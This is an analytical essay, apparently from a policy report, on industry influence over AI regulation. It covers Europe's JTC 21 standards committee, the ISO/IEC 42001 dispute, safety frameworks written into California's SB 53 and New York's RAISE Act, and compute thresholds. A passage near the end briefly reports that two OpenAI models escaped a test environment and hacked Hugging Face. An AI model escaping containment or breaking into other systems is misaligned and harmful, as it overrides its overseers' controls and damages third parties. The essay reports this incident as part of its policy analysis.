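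Under American law, the labs' antitrust risk would depend on where they pursued a standard. If several of them jointly lobbied Congress for a rule that open-weight developers couldn't meet, *Noerr* would generally protect them, even if they wanted to hurt those competitors. If they packed the vote on the same rule in a private standards body, *Allied Tube* would leave them open to a lawsuit. The antitrust exemption that the labs have requested could block a suit like Carlon's if it covered joint decisions on standards, but not if it covered only the sharing of safety research.

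## Who writes Europe's AI standards, and whether it shows in the text

The boiler and conduit cases are well documented because lawyers could demand the companies' papers. No one has used a lawsuit to obtain the files of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. But campaigners have counted its members, a researcher has joined it and interviewed 16 members, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined how the Commission supervises it.

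### How the committee works

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. An expert usually joins through a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. These bodies generally charge the expert's employer an annual fee, but exempt academics and small businesses. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but they have no vote.

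*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a French doctoral thesis, draws on interviews she conducted between April and October 2024 and on meetings she attended of the group drafting the committee's main text, the "trustworthiness framework". Most drafting happens online in working groups, where an editor collects comments on each standard and steers the wording. The national delegations meet in person every few months to make decisions, such as whether to start a new standard. They work by consensus, which one interviewee defined as the lack of sustained opposition. The same interviewee said a project needs support from around 70 per cent of countries, but Gornet considers that figure largely theoretical because the real threshold depends on the decision and its context.

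A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote that gives larger countries more weight.

The time required is a bigger obstacle to taking part than the fee. One of Gornet's interviewees spent about 300 hours a year on a single working group, and experts who tried to follow everything could have 11 hours of meetings a week. The standards bodies don't pay them. A large company can make the work part of somebody's job, while academics depend on grants they must keep reapplying for. Hundreds of people have registered, but one interviewee estimated that only about fifteen were active across all the groups.

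Outsiders can see very little of who writes Europe's AI standards or how. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies involved, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that even the members' own online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. To find out who employs the person arguing for a clause, a member has to ask or look on LinkedIn.

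### Three attempts to count the members

The best-known count of JTC 21 members comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others whom posts or conference pages described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society.

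About 13 people, or one in eleven of everyone counted, worked for American firms. They made up nearly a quarter of the company representatives, more than half of whom were European. The American firms sent more people each, however. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The group names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to think some kinds of member are more likely than others to declare their membership online, but consultants have a good reason to advertise theirs because they sell their knowledge of standards. One of Gornet's interviewees also complained about people who publicise their membership without ever contributing. The count may therefore overstate the consultancies' share.

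The other two counts give different results. Gornet had access to one working group's list of 218 members and looked up their employers. Three in four came from the private sector, which she defined broadly to include consumer groups, trade unions and the standards bodies themselves. Multinational companies made up almost a third.

The European Commission at first accepted that industry was in the majority, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). A year later it cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Membership may have changed in between. The people who answer a questionnaire about diversity may also not be typical, or some of the independents may be consultants whom the campaigners had counted with industry. Outsiders can't check, because the results are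 on the members' platform.

None of these counts shows who writes the text. If only fifteen people are active, a company with three diligent experts could influence the text more than thirty registered members who just read the emails.

### What companies can do with their seats

The national delegations hold the votes, so they deserve more attention than the membership list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry supplies more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and civil society has two of the 89 seats on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, including Ireland's.

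Delegation heads must present the position their national committee has agreed, so they can't simply vote as their employer wants, but they do have some discretion. One committee member told the campaigners that a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object. Another watched people from seven countries make much the same point, then realised they all had the same line manager. That sounds like a milder version of Allied Tube's recruited voters, although these were working experts and there is no evidence that they changed a decision.

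The EU has tried to limit foreign influence over these standards. In 2022 it changed the law so that only the national bodies of the EU and its close partners make decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission also left a third standards body, ETSI, out of its AI request. Companies can join ETSI directly, and the Commission had complained that multinationals held too many votes there. But neither measure affects an American company's employee who sits in a European delegation.

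A company may be able to shape a standard without needing votes if it supplies the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafters often start with no text and ask members to submit some. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame", he said, and a standard close to a company's existing policy is easier for that company to follow. This is the most plausible way for a leading developer's practice to become the regulatory default, but Shrishak didn't give an example of a clause that began as a company's policy.

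The head of a small company gave Gornet the frankest account of using a standard to promote one's own technology. They said it helped the business if as many countries as possible adopted the company's view of a technical concept, because it could then tell customers that its product already did what the standard described. They added that the balance of power with large companies had shifted once people saw who was writing the standards. Incumbents can do the same with more staff, but a committee with so few active writers also gives an opening to any small firm willing to do the work.

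In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission defended the companies' role, arguing that standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also pointed out that the small-business association chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that the consumer association has experts in every group. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but don't draft the standards.

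The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own advisory groups to CEN and CENELEC, on the grounds that these would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a much weaker one to disclosing them, because CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer and each consultant's client without excluding anybody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

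### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest record of companies pressing for a particular text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to be used to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

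There were two main objections. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The other objection was that "risk" means risk to the organisation in the international standard, but risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects some qualified women. The developer expects complaints about the fault to cost it €100,000, while a repair would cost €500,000. A company that manages only the risk to itself could reasonably leave the fault alone. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants also counts, even if the developer never pays for it.

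The companies lost on the main point, because the European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement. JTC 21 wrote its own standard instead, EN 18286, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal in October 2026. JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the international text line by line and keep whatever fitted, so some of that wording may survive.

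If ISO/IEC 42001 had prevailed, that would have been better evidence that companies weaken rules than that they write their own designs into them. A standard about management processes doesn't favour closed weights over open ones, or one safety technique over another. It would have suited companies that already followed it and required less of their products. The expert who sat on both committees similarly complained that technology companies' lobbying often kept international AI standards in general as recommendations, which can't support a presumption of conformity as requirements can.

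ISO and IEC texts have influenced the committee's other work too. According to a JTC 21 progress chart from autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. So company employees edited several of the texts that JTC 21 started from. But JTC 21 also writes standards that the Commission never requested, and a standard gains legal force under the Act only if the Commission cites it.

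Companies also seem to have lost an earlier dispute. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry at first opposed the trustworthiness framework, which was meant to give small companies a single entry point to the Act's requirements, and that the Commission's support kept it alive. In both disputes, the companies failed because the Commission opposed them. But two disputes are a small sample, and researchers are more likely to hear about a public row than about a clause that everyone accepted because nobody had time to write an alternative.

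### Whether the text assumes one kind of system

Corporate Europe Observatory shows that companies took part in JTC 21 in large numbers and tried to steer its work. It does not identify any clause in a JTC 21 standard that changed because a company asked, or any clause that assumes closed weights, a very large training run or a particular safety method.

Such clauses may be rare because the Commission asked the committee for standards on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control, not on the general-purpose models that the leading labs sell. A standard on hiring software could still favour one design, for example by requiring records that only a system on the developer's own servers can keep. But disputes about how to train or release the most capable models mostly arise elsewhere.

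The drafts were also fairly general when Gornet did her interviews. One expert said the trustworthiness framework's requirements didn't specify how high a threshold should be or which technique a company must use to validate its system. That leaves room for unusual designs, though an assessor judging one may fall back on what the leading companies do.

The European Commission wants the standards to be more precise. It reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were. The checklist it described to the Ombudsman calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It also says requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. These demands are sensible for a regulator that has to enforce the standards. But the more exactly a standard describes a product,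 the more likely it is to fit some designs better than others, so a bias towards one architecture could come from the Commission's wish for clarity as easily as from a company's lobbying.

Clauses are hard to trace back to a company because experts contribute anonymously. One expert told Gornet that they had learned to leave out their sources, because opponents would search those sources for something to discredit the proposal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires the disclosure of harmonised standards, so people can now ask to read EN 18286, but they can't compare it with earlier drafts. The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

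An older dispute at ISO and IEC shows what stronger evidence would look like. In 2006 they adopted a standard format for office documents, which IBM supported. Microsoft then proposed the format behind its own Office software as a second standard. Gornet recounts that the proposal failed at first but passed in 2008 amid accusations of committee stuffing and vote buying. The design, the company behind it and the vote are all on record. However, the new standard didn't exclude the earlier format, which remained a standard.

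### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (complaint 2025/1974/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. She thought this was hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

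The Commission replied that it accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the final standards, but not for their technical content. Anjinho was only partly satisfied, and wrote in April 2026 that important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

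In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. It also encourages the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggests ways to do so.

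The Ombudsman rejected the accusation that the Commission neglected its duties. Her decision doesn't settle how much influence companies have, because she supervises EU institutions and has no authority over Microsoft or CEN. Her finding that the Commission's review is meaningful matters because that review is the main protection against a text that suits its drafters too well. But the Commission checks whether a standard meets the Act's requirements, and a standard could meet them and still make one design much easier to defend than another.

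### Taking the drafting away from the committee

Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to change who drafts the most contentious standards. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their proposal. Private standards bodies would keep making products work together and setting minimum levels of health and safety, which they do well. Where a provider's interests conflict with other people's, or a standard causes serious political disagreement, the Commission would preside over the drafting of common specifications in a more open process.

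Yeung and Shaw worry mainly that well-resourced companies will weaken the protection of fundamental rights. Their plan might also help developers of unusual systems, who could argue for their methods in public without first persuading a national delegation.

Several of the experts Gornet interviewed doubted that the European Commission had enough technical knowledge to write common specifications itself, and expected it to ask the same JTC 21 members to do it. One thought this would at least let the Commission choose experts it trusted and avoid the lobbyists. Another warned that it would mean giving up the consensus procedure, which gives a standard its legitimacy. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

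### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. The deadline moved to August 2025, and the committee missed that too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures", which the two bodies adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work. By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any AI standards in the Official Journal. It cited the first, EN 18286, in October 2026, and that standard covers only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's original request. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws.

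Companies caused some of this delay. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year, and some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies may have wanted that, because they prefer to settle standards at the international level. The delay had other causes too. One of Gornet's interviewees said it took two years to write the two paragraphs that launched the trustworthiness framework. Another thought civil society's participation had slowed the technical discussions. The committee was also short of drafters, and most of its members had never written a harmonised standard.

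The postponement gives every provider of high-risk systems more time, whatever its size or design. But the lack of standards is harder on small companies, which may have to wait for the committee to explain what "appropriate" data governance means. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work it out.

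## Whether companies' own safety frameworks have become law

Europe's disputed standards on high-risk systems barely apply to the most capable general-purpose models. For those, lawmakers have relied mainly on safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws requiring the largest developers to have one, and signatories to an EU code had committed to the same. This is the clearest case of a leading lab's practice becoming law, although the laws adopted the form of the practice much more than its content.

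### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The third level covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines. A model at this level needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold the model back if the protections weren't ready.

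OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI scored models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a list of "critical capability levels", but it promised less about what would happen if its safeguards were not ready in time.

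All three policies use test results to determine which safeguards a company needs before it can proceed. For example, if a test shows that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company must add certain protections before it releases the model. The idea came partly from the nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum published guidance on what a safety framework should contain, which made it easier to present several companies' policies as one industry practice.

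Governments adopted the idea at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and China's Zhipu, all of which published model weights, and Cohere, whose chief executive now accuses the leading labs of writing the rules for themselves. The commitments had no legal force, but developers with different designs and interests had accepted that it was reasonable to ask for a framework.

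### How the European code was drafted

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models applies only to the most capable models. The AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

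The chairs held separate workshops with model providers, which gave them better access than most other participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak and often had to vote online on which questions the chairs would answer. The providers' extra access doesn't prove that any of them got a clause changed.

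The list of risks that every provider had to assess shrank during the code's drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that providers only had to consider. Birhane and colleagues describe the code as diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. This is fair as an account of the trend but slightly overstates the result. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the final code, providers must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks arising from their model's capabilities and decide whether these meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The provider therefore makes the first judgement on whether a threat to human rights counts.

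Three of the four specified risks match those the labs' frameworks already covered. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is evidence that the drafters did not simply copy the companies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked, three months before the code required companies to address manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The company may have had other reasons, but by then the code could influence company policy as well as draw on it.

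The rest of the chapter adopts the labs' basic method but makes it more demanding. A provider must define risk tiers linked to capabilities, as the labs already did, but also leave a safety margin for improvements in the model and the limits of its tests. Its evaluations must cover the model working with tools or as part of an agent that takes a series of actions, since testing only single questions could miss what the model can do. Independent outside evaluators also have a role, although the code allows exceptions. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or withhold it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

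Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts in early 2025. Google signed the final code anyway, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatories included developers of both open and closed models, which suggests that the safety chapter didn't obviously favour either.

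### California's law

SB 53 began with Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to advise on a replacement. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and finished its report in June (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

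In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, California's legislature finds that the major developers have already established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report enough. The law therefore requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, reviews them before release, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

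SB 53's definition of a catastrophe also resembles the one in the labs' early frameworks. It covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but not discrimination or manipulation. The law's reporting duty also fits the labs' existing practice, because a developer can publish the required information in its usual system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and test results.

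Some of the resemblance came through the expert group. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 16 July, shows that the bill did not yet require developers to state capability thresholds, the central element of the companies' frameworks. The committee added that requirement on the experts' recommendation. It also added a duty to report imminent dangers within 24 hours and, from 2030, independent audits of whether each developer followed its own policy.

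Legislators removed the audits from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, dated 11 September, lists them among the provisions removed or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, developers would send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. The July bill had required a policy "in specific detail", while the final law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. Three trade associations thanked the bill's sponsor for reducing the level of detail. They also requested further changes, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which they did not get.

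Anthropic supported SB 53 and named its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what the bill would require. "Now all covered models will be legally held to this standard," the company wrote in a letter that the committee quoted. It also praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. So Anthropic wanted the law to make its competitors publish a policy like its own, without the state writing that policy.

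### New York's law, before and after

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and prohibited them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if their own policies allowed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. They introduced the amendments in January, and she signed them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The changes also followed pressure from the technology industry,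 while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

The amendments replaced most of the bill with California's text. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they removed the audit, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Copying can't explain the loss of the employee protections, because California's law has such protections.

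New York kept or added a few duties of its own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Frameworks must describe the ten topics "in detail", which restores some of what California's trade associations had removed. Developers must also file a statement of who owns them and help fund a new oversight office, which can write further rules. The office must agree to a developer's schedule for reporting on internal risks, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

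The table compares the company policies with the three sets of rules.

| Element | Company frameworks, 2023–24 | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own | Provider sets tiers, covering at least four risks | Company sets and explains its own | Same, "in detail" |
| Tests before release | Company's own schedule and methods | Required, including with tools | Summary due by release; methods left to company | Same as California |
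| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Yes | Yes, with a safety margin | Company explains its approach | Same, "in detail" |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Required if risk is unacceptable | Not required | Ban removed |
| Outside checks | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company explains its use of them; audit removed | Same; audit removed |
| Serious incident notices | No legal deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

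The thresholds, tests and safeguards came from the companies' policies. Legislators and the code's drafters added the deadlines for reporting incidents. The American laws lack the two elements that would have let someone other than the developer decide whether its precautions were good enough.

### Making a company follow its own policy

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers' voluntary safety policies enforceable without prescribing what they must contain. California's committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Once a developer publishes its explanation, it must do what it said, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't.

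Suppose company C's framework promises that outside testers will spend 200 hours trying to break a model's safeguards before release, while company D's promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. Both then release equally dangerous models without any outside testing. C has broken the law, but D probably hasn't, provided that it considered outside testing and described its decision honestly. The law can therefore punish the company that made the better promise, which gives that company a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

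A developer's freedom to write its own framework has some limits. It must address all ten topics, including outside assessment. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and the law protects its employees in California if they report dangers or violations. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Journalists and competitors can then compare the versions, and a company that weakens its policy may lose customers or staff.

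No developer has to copy the leading labs' frameworks, but they could still influence everyone else's. The first of the ten topics is how a developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". As with vaguely worded standards, the obvious place to look for these is what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published. The framework is also a kind of default, because even a developer that thinks capability thresholds are a poor basis for safety must explain how it defines and assesses them.

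The law now also influences companies' own safety frameworks. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's governance framework sets out its protocols for reducing risk as California's law defines them.

### What happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful competitors continued, the world could end up less safe.

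SB 53 did not prevent this, because it does not require developers to pause and allows any change that they publish and justify in time. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and had kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can apparently put its cautious legal commitments in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, and the duty to comply may then never apply to the ambitious promises.

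The amended RAISE Act has the same 30-day clause, so it wouldn't have prevented the change either. New York's original bill would still have let Anthropic rewrite its policy, but would have prohibited it from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The EU code also requires more. Its signatories, including Anthropic, must restrict or withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable, whether or not their competitors do the same. Each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the requirement, but the AI Office can challenge those criteria. Part of the promise Anthropic abandoned therefore still applies in Europe, under a code that Anthropic can't amend.

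This episode counts against the claim that incumbents turn their designs into law. If California had made Anthropic's 2023 policy the legal standard, the company would have needed the legislature's permission to drop its most demanding clause. The episode also counts against the argument that a common minimum standard protects careful companies from competition. Anthropic had backed SB 53 partly for that reason, yet after the law passed, it cited competition when it withdrew the promise. SB 53 can do little about that pressure because it lets each company set its own minimum.

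### Asking one regime to count for another

A company that has helped shape one set of rules, or has already paid to follow it, has a reason to want other governments to accept it. On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models.

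There are good reasons for such a rule. Describing the same test to three governments in three formats adds little safety, and federal agencies have access to secret information about weapons that states lack. OpenAI (2025) presented the letter as a call to harmonise rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. It also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger ones could more easily bear, which doesn't fit well with a plan to burden small competitors.

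However, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant once they had signed, and a company can sign a code and then break it. An agreement with a federal agency may also contain whatever the two sides negotiate, and the agency might not have time to negotiate with every developer. If California had agreed, a developer could have satisfied its law by signing a code drafted in Brussels, partly through workshops for model providers, without any Californian official checking whether the developer followed it.

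The legislature accepted a much narrower version. Under SB 53, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's rules, but only for reporting serious incidents, and only if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option and doesn't meet the federal requirements violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal requirements become too weak to qualify. Neither the EU code nor a private agreement with an agency qualifies. New York adopted the same arrangement but also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

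OpenAI therefore failed to get most of what it asked for, but similar state laws can achieve much of the same harmonisation. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it within months. The final New York law conforms to California's on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer that has prepared for California will have little left to do in New York, at least until the new office writes its own rules.

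### Capture or copying

The simplest explanation for these laws is that legislators needed a way to manage catastrophic risks from AI, and the companies' frameworks were the only developed method. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. California's legislature said it was building on industry practice, and New York's repeated the finding almost word for word. Independent experts recommended the capability thresholds, and advocacy groups sponsored the Californian bill. OpenAI lobbied against that bill, so any plan by the leading labs to write their policies into law was poorly coordinated.

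Copying is a much weaker explanation for what the American laws leave out, because legislators had already written alternatives. SB 1047 included outside audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and New York's legislature had passed both provisions. California's committee had added audits to SB 53 on the advice of the governor's experts, so removing them went against independent advice.

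Legislators removed the audits because industry objected to them, a kind of influence that the membership lists of Europe's standards committee can't show. The legislative committee's analysis doesn't show which company pressed hardest. The registered opponents were mostly trade associations, and Anthropic was on the other side. New York's governor gave a different reason for her changes, and she may well have believed that the original bill was too vague. Wanting to match California would also explain most of her changes. But industry pressure explains the pattern across both states better than copying alone does.

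That influence mostly weakened the rules. It did not make them fit one company's architecture, because a developer can write a framework whether it keeps its weights private or publishes them. Meta wrote one in February 2025, while it was releasing open models. There is also no evidence that requiring a framework has driven any developer out of the market. The American laws are therefore better evidence for the critics who expect exemptions and vague duties than for those who expect incumbents to use safety rules against their rivals.

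OpenAI's latest proposal could be a better test of the second group's theory. In August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI had already strengthened its own security, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that the proposal could both become a "moat" against newer competitors and be necessary. Much would depend on whether California requires developers to detect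 a model that breaks into another system but leaves the method to them, or requires the kind of monitoring that OpenAI has already built.

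## Whether AI rules assume large training runs and closed weights

California and New York let each large developer write its own safety framework. Both states and the EU decide which developers need one mainly by how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Some European duties, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, are also much easier for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The rules may therefore assume two of the leading labs' design choices, very large training runs and closed weights. Large training runs mainly bring a developer extra duties. Closed weights do give it a legal advantage, though a narrower one than critics might expect.

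### How the compute thresholds work

Regulators count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model normally falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which requires its provider to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

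The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can contest it by showing that its model's capabilities don't present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the Act's criteria for doing so concerns computation.

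Developers can estimate training computation with a short formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines that fits this formula, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

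Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. That takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The extra text probably makes little difference to what the model can do, but the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out a full risk assessment. The table applies the same formula to these two models, a larger invented one and two real ones.

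| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU threshold (10^25) | California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, less data | 100 billion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Invented model, more data | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Larger invented model | 500 billion | 34 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
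| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is the base of DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled leading Western systems in January 2025. R1 needed further training but probably still stayed below both thresholds.

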